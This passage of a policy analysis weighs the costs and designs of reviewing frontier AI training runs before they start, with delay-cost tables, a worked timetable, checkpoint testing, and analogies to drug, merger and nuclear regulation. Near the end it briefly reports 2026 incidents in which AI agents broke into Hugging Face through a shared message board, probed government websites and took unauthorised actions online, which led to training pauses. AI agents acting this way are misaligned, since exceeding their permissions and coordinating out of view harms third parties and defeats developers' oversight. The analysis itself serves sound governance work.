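Suppose other work recovers 80% of a cluster's value, so that s is 0.2. Holding the one-gigawatt cluster then costs about $145 million for 30 days, $430 million for 90 days and $1.8 billion for a year. Holding the 50,000 H100s costs $12 million, $36 million and $146 million over the same periods. The most important unknown in the estimate is s, and nobody has published a measured value of it for a delayed frontier run.

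Delaying one large run gives a government's reviewers time to check it, but doesn't slow the developer's research by the same amount. During the delay, the developer can work on smaller runs below the compute threshold and on experiments that make the large run more powerful.

### Idle chips, late revenue and lost position

A delay can also make the finished model late. The earlier example of a flagship model, whose $5 billion in value arrives evenly over a year, helps separate the effect of lateness from the cost of holding computing power.

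If the model earns the same $5 billion but starts later, the developer loses only the return on that money during the delay. At 8% a year, a 30-day delay costs $33 million. If a rival will release a better model on a fixed date and take the customers, every day of delay shortens the time the developer's model has to earn money. The table applies both assumptions to the hypothetical run on 50,000 H100s.

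| Delay | Idle chips, none reused | Idle chips, s = 0.2 | Revenue arrives later | Revenue lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $60 million | $12 million | $33 million | $411 million |
| 90 days | $180 million | $36 million | $99 million | $1.2 billion |
| One year | $730 million | $146 million | $400 million | $5 billion |

The loss of position against rivals is by far the largest cost in this example. It may be larger than the table shows, since customers who switch might not come back, and a developer that uses its best model for its own research would also start its next model later. A less valuable model on a larger cluster could reverse the order. If the one-gigawatt cluster stood completely idle, the chips would cost more than the lost revenue for any model worth less than $8.8 billion a year. With s at 0.2, that figure falls to about $1.8 billion. A developer would presumably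 expect a model to be worth more than that before giving it a whole gigawatt.

Much of this loss is a rival's gain, so society loses less than the company does. A rule that delayed all domestic developers equally would change their positions relative to each other much less, but they would still lose ground to developers abroad. A rule that applied to one company but not its closest rival would harm competition the most.

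Idle chips are closer to pure waste, because nobody gets the computation. For a one-gigawatt cluster with s at 0.2, a 30-day hold wastes about $145 million. If a review of that length reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points, its expected benefit would cover the waste. The review would have to reduce the risk further to also make up for the delay in benefits to users.

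### What a developer gains by waiting

Training methods and chips keep improving, so a run that starts later can achieve more for the same money. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed deadline should start. An early start allows a longer run and a late start allows better technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to:

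e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first part is the quality of the technology when the run starts, and the second is the length of the run. Postponing the start by one day improves the technology by a fraction g/365, with g measured per year, and shortens the run by one day. The gain and the loss are equal when the run's length, T − S, is 1/g. A developer would do better to start later if its planned run is longer than this, and earlier if it is shorter.

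Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computation a dollar could buy was growing at a rate of 0.281 a year, which gives a best length of 3.55 years for a training run. Accounting for improving algorithms reduced that to 1.22 years, and also accounting for growing training budgets reduced it to six and a half months.

Epoch AI has since updated its estimates of these rates. It now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so a developer needs a third as much compute for the same result, and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar recent estimates of algorithmic progress, one of about threefold a year and another of about fourfold, from Anthropic's chief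 executive, Dario Amodei.

A developer with a finished cluster has already bought its chips, so it gains only from better algorithms during a review. At a threefold improvement a year, these algorithms affect the hypothetical 70-day run as follows.

| Delay before the start | Extra effective compute from a 70-day run | Days needed for the original result | How late the original result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
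| 30 days | 9% | 64 | 24 days |
| 90 days | 31% | 53 | 73 days |
| One year | 200% | 23 | 318 days |

If the developer settles for the original result, it saves about 6, 17 or 47 days of training, worth $12 million, $33 million or $93 million at $2 million a day. The saving covers only 13% to 20% of the cost of a fully idle cluster. But if other work keeps s down to 0.2, it covers nearly all the cost of the idle chips for delays of up to 90 days. On these assumptions, a short review of a run on a well-used cluster wastes almost no computing power, and most of the remaining cost comes from the late release.

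The result is much worse if the deadline can't move. A 30-day review would leave the 70-day run only 40 days, and even with better algorithms the run would reach about 63% of its planned effective compute. A run of seven and a half months, roughly what the trend implies for frontier models at the end of 2026, would still reach about 95%. Long runs lose less because they are close to the length at which an extra month of training adds no more effective compute than a month of algorithmic progress.

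These gains may be optimistic. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year, so a 90-day wait could add between 19% and 56%. Progress is also uneven. A developer might wait three months and find nothing it can use, or find a better method that requires new rehearsal runs before it is safe to try at full scale. If the developer changes the design after the review, officials may have to review the plan again.

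Better algorithms come from running experiments, so a developer that leaves its cluster idle contributes little and has to rely on what others publish. If it uses the cluster for research, it can produce some of the progress itself. A long delay imposed on every developer might slow the algorithmic progress that was supposed to offset the delay. Rivals can also use any published improvements, so waiting reduces the cost of a run without restoring the developer's lead.

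Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their model may not apply to developers that rent a small part of a large pool of chips. Such a developer could wait, then recover much of the lost time by training on many more chips. During the 2026 shortage, though, it might not have been able to find the extra chips.

### Delays in environmental review and drug development

Environmental reviews under NEPA show how long a review can take without a firm time limit. In 2020, the Council on Environmental Quality reported on 1,276 environmental impact statements for which agencies issued decisions between 2010 and 2018. The process took 4.5 years on average, from the formal notice that an agency would prepare a statement to the final decision. The median was 3.5 years, with a quarter taking less than 2.2 years and a quarter taking more than six.

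Leaving a gigawatt cluster idle for 4.5 years would cost about $40 billion at $24.1 million a day, which is roughly the cluster's purchase price. Its chips would probably be too old for frontier training by then. No developer would buy chips under those conditions, so a review that slow would in practice stop new runs or move them elsewhere.

The averages overstate the delay that the reviews cause. During those years, agencies and companies also design the project, raise money and apply for other permits, and they rarely have finished equipment waiting. But the Council's figures leave out any work done before the formal notice.

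In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish a shorter environmental assessment. An agency can extend either deadline after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs. If the agency misses the deadline, the project is not automatically approved, but its sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline, normally within 90 days of the court's order. Even a two-year limit would be far too slow for AI training, since leaving a gigawatt cluster fully idle for that long would cost $17.6 billion.

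Drug development is a closer comparison for lost revenue. Zachary Smith, Joseph DiMasi and Kenneth Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated in 2024 that each day of delay costs a company about $500,000 in lost sales of a typical drug, more than twelve times the direct cost of running a clinical trial, which was about $40,000 a day. In the example of the $5 billion model, the revenue lost to rivals is about seven times the cost of the idle chips, even if the developer finds no other use for them.

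Delays reduce sales of drugs and AI models for different reasons. A drug's patent expires on a fixed date, so a late approval shortens the period in which the company can sell the drug without competition from generic versions. American law makes up for some of the time lost to testing and regulatory review by extending one patent on the drug by up to five years. An AI model loses its market when a better one appears, and a government can't postpone that date for a developer whose review ran late.

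## Ways to review early without a long halt

The main drawback of an early review is the wait, so a review is much less disruptive if it can take place while the developer is still busy with something else. Regulators of drugs, mergers and nuclear plants all check projects before a dangerous or expensive step, and they handle the wait in different ways.

### Thirty days for a drug trial

An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application with its animal results, manufacturing details and plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

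The FDA can order a hold before a trial or during it. For a first trial in people, the grounds include an unreasonable risk of injury, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the risk. Once a hold is in place, the company has to wait for the FDA to lift it and can't go ahead just because the FDA hasn't replied.

When the FDA drew up these procedures, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had used up its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the process gives reviewers little time to decide, and that it had designed the hold procedures accordingly. Automatic permission is safer if officials can stop a project quickly and argue about it afterwards.

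Some emergency studies enrol patients who can't give consent, for example because they are unconscious. These studies can't begin just because the FDA hasn't objected. They need its written permission, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile (2025), though the agency still has to answer within 30 days.

The FDA puts roughly one new application in ten on hold, so the 30-day review is more than a formality. But reviewers can't catch a danger that nobody has seen yet. In 1993, researchers gave the hepatitis drug fialuridine to 15 patients in a trial at the National Institutes of Health. Five died of liver damage that the animal studies had not predicted. The researchers stopped the trial when patients fell ill, but their liver damage continued after they stopped taking the drug.

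For AI training, a similar rule would let a run start 30 days after the developer filed its plan, unless the regulator objected on one of a few listed grounds, such as weak security or the lack of a workable shutdown plan. The developer could file during its rehearsal runs, so the cluster would not have to sit idle. The regulator would keep the power to stop the run later. Very large runs could require written permission, as the emergency trials do.

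### Waiting periods for mergers

Before 1976, American antitrust officials often learned of a merger too late to prevent it. The El Paso Natural Gas Company bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the government took 17 years to undo the deal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made companies report large mergers in advance and wait before completing them. The wait is usually 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders.

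If officials do nothing, the companies can complete the deal. If officials have doubts, they can make a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, which often takes months. To block a merger against the companies' will, the government has to go to court. It can also sue after the waiting period ends, even if officials didn't object earlier.

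Officials make a second request for only a few percent of reported deals. A company that expects a second request can withdraw its filing and resubmit it, which gives officials another 30 days and may avoid the longer investigation. Filing fees, which range from about $30,000 to more than $2 million, help pay for the reviews.

As in merger review, a training regulator could read a short filing for every large run and investigate only the few that looked worrying. Fees could pay for the staff. But a second request for information would be very expensive if it arrived when the cluster was ready, because the developer would have to find other work for its chips while it waited. Merging companies can keep running their separate businesses during a review.

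### One licence or two for a nuclear plant

Calvert Cliffs was covered by a two-step system of construction permits and operating licences. A utility could start building with a preliminary design, but it risked demands for expensive changes after the plant was finished. Justice Douglas, in his Power Reactor dissent, feared instead that officials would find it too hard to refuse an operating licence once the plant was built.

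In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added an optional combined licence. The utility submits a nearly complete design, and the main hearing takes place before construction. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the plant must pass. Before the utility loads fuel, the Commission has to find that the plant has passed them, but it doesn't reopen the whole design. Under either system, the utility can't treat a lack of response from the Commission as permission.

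The combined licence settles arguments early, but it has not made nuclear projects quick or cheap. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 and got a licence for two reactors in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion. Two South Carolina utilities got a similar licence in 2012 and abandoned their reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Of the 14 reactors that received combined licences in the first wave, only the two at Vogtle have operated.

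Builders of new types of reactor, including Kairos Power and TerraPower, have used the older two-step system because it lets them start before the design is final. A frontier training run resembles these projects more than it does a standard reactor, since the developer may not have designed the post-training when pretraining starts. A narrow first check on security and a broader one on the trained model therefore suit a training run better than a single early decision.

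The useful idea in the combined licence is to agree on the tests in advance. If the developer and regulator write down before the run starts which results will let it continue, neither can easily change the standard once the money is spent.

| | Drug trial | Merger | Reactor, two steps | Reactor, combined licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to give a new drug to people | A deal above a set size | A plan to build, then a plan to operate | A plan to build and operate |
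| Time limit | 30 days | Usually 30 days, longer after a second request | None in the original rules | None in the original rules |
| If the authority is silent | The trial may start | The companies may merge | No construction or operation | No construction or operation |
| Later check | A hold at any time | A lawsuit, even after the merger | The operating licence | Tests listed in the licence |

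### A timetable for the 70-day run

These methods can be combined. A data centre takes about two years to build, so inspectors can examine its locks, network and access rules long before the developer needs a decision. If the developer trains several models on the same cluster, the cluster doesn't need a full inspection each time.

The plan for a particular run has to come later, because the developer may not settle the data and model size until a few weeks before launch. The regulator could then clear the run up to a stated limit. Drug researchers similarly start with a few people and low doses, and expand the trial only if the early results are good.

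For the hypothetical 70-day run, suppose the regulator sets the limit at 6 × 10^25 FLOP or a 200-hour time horizon, whichever comes first.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| During construction | Inspectors test the cluster's security |
| 45 days before launch | The developer files its plan while rehearsal runs continue |
| 15 days before launch | Permission takes effect unless the regulator has objected |
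| Launch | Training starts |
| Day 25 | Testers receive a saved copy, at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Day 35 | The run reaches its compute limit and continues only if the results are acceptable |

Training continues during the ten days of testing. If the tests take longer, the developer has to stop or the regulator has to extend the limit. If the tests show that the model has already passed the capability limit, the developer stops immediately.

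The regulator could base the capability limit on the developer's own forecast, which *Certified Safe* would require in its Training Authorization. A developer that forecast too low would then face an early check, and one that forecast too high would have to explain why its security was good enough for such a capable model. A limit on total compute would also cover a developer that improves one model through many rounds of post-training.

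### Testing saved copies

Many developers already say they test models during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that nine specified when or how often to run tests. Microsoft's policy calls for tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

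Anthropic's policy at the time called for a full assessment if preliminary tests showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more computation, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

Checking a model each time its training compute quadruples works badly within a single run. In the 70-day run, checks at a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the planned compute would fall on about days 4, 17 and 70. The longest gap, more than seven weeks, would come when the model was most capable. Checks every ten days would avoid that gap.

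The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, doesn't fix the interval between tests. Signatories promise to run lighter tests at suitable points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They must do a full risk assessment at least before they put the model on the market. They also promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, and to act in advance if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

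Testing a saved copy replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. It can show that a model is learning to find software flaws faster than expected, or that dangerous material got into the training data by mistake. But it can also underestimate the finished model. A half-trained model has had no post-training, so testers have to fine-tune the copy before it can attempt long tasks. Developers also usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model.

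If each check used 500 chips for five days, ten checks would take 600,000 chip-hours and cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in computing, less than 1% of the cost of the run. Stopping the whole cluster for each check would leave it idle for 50 days, at a cost of about $100 million, so regular checks are affordable only if training normally continues during them. Biology studies are too slow for this schedule.

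Scheduled tests can also miss problems in the training process itself. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and the company noticed only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Someone watching the training every day might have found the board sooner than someone testing a saved copy every few weeks.

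One way to review early without a long halt is to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants legislation to include them. Evaluators who already know the project would need less time to review a new plan. But people who work beside a team for months may become reluctant to stop its work.

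### Whether a check has stopped a run

Eight of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development. In its policy, Anthropic said it would pause training if a model in pretraining became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and would wait until that security was in place. OpenAI's policy required a halt if a model reached the "Critical" capability level before the company had specified suitable safeguards.

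Developers paused some training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. On 18 August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, a few weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents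 Probed Government Sites*.

There seems to be no public case of a developer stopping a pretraining run because a saved copy failed a scheduled test. Developers might not announce one, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often the tests find a problem. The closest case came earlier in August, when OpenAI paused some of its testing, though not training, after internal assessments of its unreleased Astra model showed "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", ABC News reports.

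Lotz (2026), however, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If it affected a one-gigawatt cluster, and other work recovered 80% of the cluster's value during that time, the unused computing power would cost about $200 million. So at least one leading developer thinks some problems are worth fixing before a run begins, even at a high cost.

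Outsiders can't confirm how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. If Anthropic had filed its planned start date with a regulator months earlier, officials could have checked whether the delay moved that date.

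Lotz also reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. As with mergers, the wait has a fixed length, so the company can plan other work around it, but no outside authority can extend it.

### When an early review pays

An early review is worthwhile if:

q × V > D + w × W

- q is the chance that the review rightly stops or changes a run.
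- V is the money and harm saved when it does, beyond what a later review would have saved.
- D is the cost of the review and the delay, which every run bears.
- w is the chance that the review wrongly stops or holds up a run.
- W is the cost of each such mistake.

Two hypothetical reviews of the 70-day run show how much a review's design matters. In both, V is $2 billion, and the finished model is the $5 billion one from the earlier examples. The chips recover 80% of their value through other work during a delay, and officials' time costs $1 million.

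In the favourable case, the review is a security check with automatic permission, and most of the check takes place before the cluster is ready. It delays the launch by five days. Inspectors find a serious weakness in 10% of reviews, and a tenth of those weaknesses would otherwise have led to a damaging theft, so q is 1%. In another 5% of reviews, they wrongly hold up the run for 30 days.

In the unfavourable case, a 90-day approval process starts when the cluster is finished and relies on a forecast of the model's abilities. The error rates are those from the earlier example of 1,000 planned runs, in which the regulator rightly refused 14 and wrongly refused 196. Each wrongly refused run costs society $500 million.

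| | Security check | 90-day approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct intervention (q) | 1% | 1.4% |
| Saving from each one (V) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Idle chips | $2 million | $36 million |
| Later benefits | $5.5 million | $99 million |
| Officials' time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of review and delay (D) | $8.5 million | $136 million |
| Chance of a mistake (w) | 5% | 19.6% |
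| Cost of each mistake (W) | $45 million | $500 million |
| Expected saving (q × V) | $20 million | $28 million |
| Expected cost (D + w × W) | $10.8 million | $234 million |
| Net result | Gain of about $9 million | Loss of about $206 million |

A review breaks even when V, the saving from each correct intervention, equals (D + w × W)/q. That break-even saving is about $1.1 billion for the security check and about $16.7 billion for the 90-day approval. If each correct intervention saves $2 billion, the security check breaks even when q is about 0.54%.

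Better forecasts alone would not make the 90-day approval worthwhile. Only 20 of the 1,000 runs are dangerous, so even a perfect forecast would save an average of only $40 million per run, while the delay would cost $136 million. Shortening the wait matters more in this example than improving the forecast. But if each dangerous run would cause $100 billion of damage, even the slow and inaccurate review would save $1.4 billion per run, far more than it would cost.

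A developer would calculate the cost differently. If rivals took its customers during the delay, it would lose about $68 million in revenue over five days. It would then oppose even the security check, although rivals would gain most of the revenue it lost.

### Silence from an understaffed agency

Automatic permission protects developers from a slow regulator, but an agency with too few reviewers would let some runs start without anyone reading the plans. Developers might file at the same time to make this more likely.

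In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar deadline for reviewing finished models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the centre's capacity. Missing a deadline to review a training run could be worse than missing one to review a release, because the resulting model could be stolen.

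An agency that is short of time may order holds just to avoid approving a plan by default. The law could allow one fixed extension with written reasons, and start the review period only when the filing is complete. It could also require a signed inspection report for security but let the rest of the plan be approved automatically.

### Paperwork without judgement

Reviewers with a deadline and a checklist may confirm that every document is present without asking whether the plan is good. Khan makes a related criticism of the yearly audits in OpenAI's proposal, which would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

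The tests in a combined nuclear licence are useful because engineers broadly agree on what a safe reactor design looks like and can check whether the utility built that design. AI developers have no comparable standard for a safe model, so a long list of tests could give false confidence. Inspectors can still learn a lot from the practical tests of security and shutdown described earlier, especially if the tests are unannounced.

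### Limits that go out of date

A compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train now will take 2 × 10^25 in a year and about 7 × 10^24 in two. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could track progress through compute because developers were improving their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make compute a less reliable measure of progress.

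Limits based on capability avoid part of the problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability. But such limits require measuring capability, and many existing tests are too easy for the best models. According to Khan, there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself.

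Developers can also loosen limits they set for themselves. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months, and a later one allowed six months between tests. A public regulator would have less freedom, because an American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons before it changes a binding requirement. By then the new limit might be out of date. Congress could avoid this delay by writing only the grounds for setting a limit into the statute and letting officials choose the figure when they clear each run.
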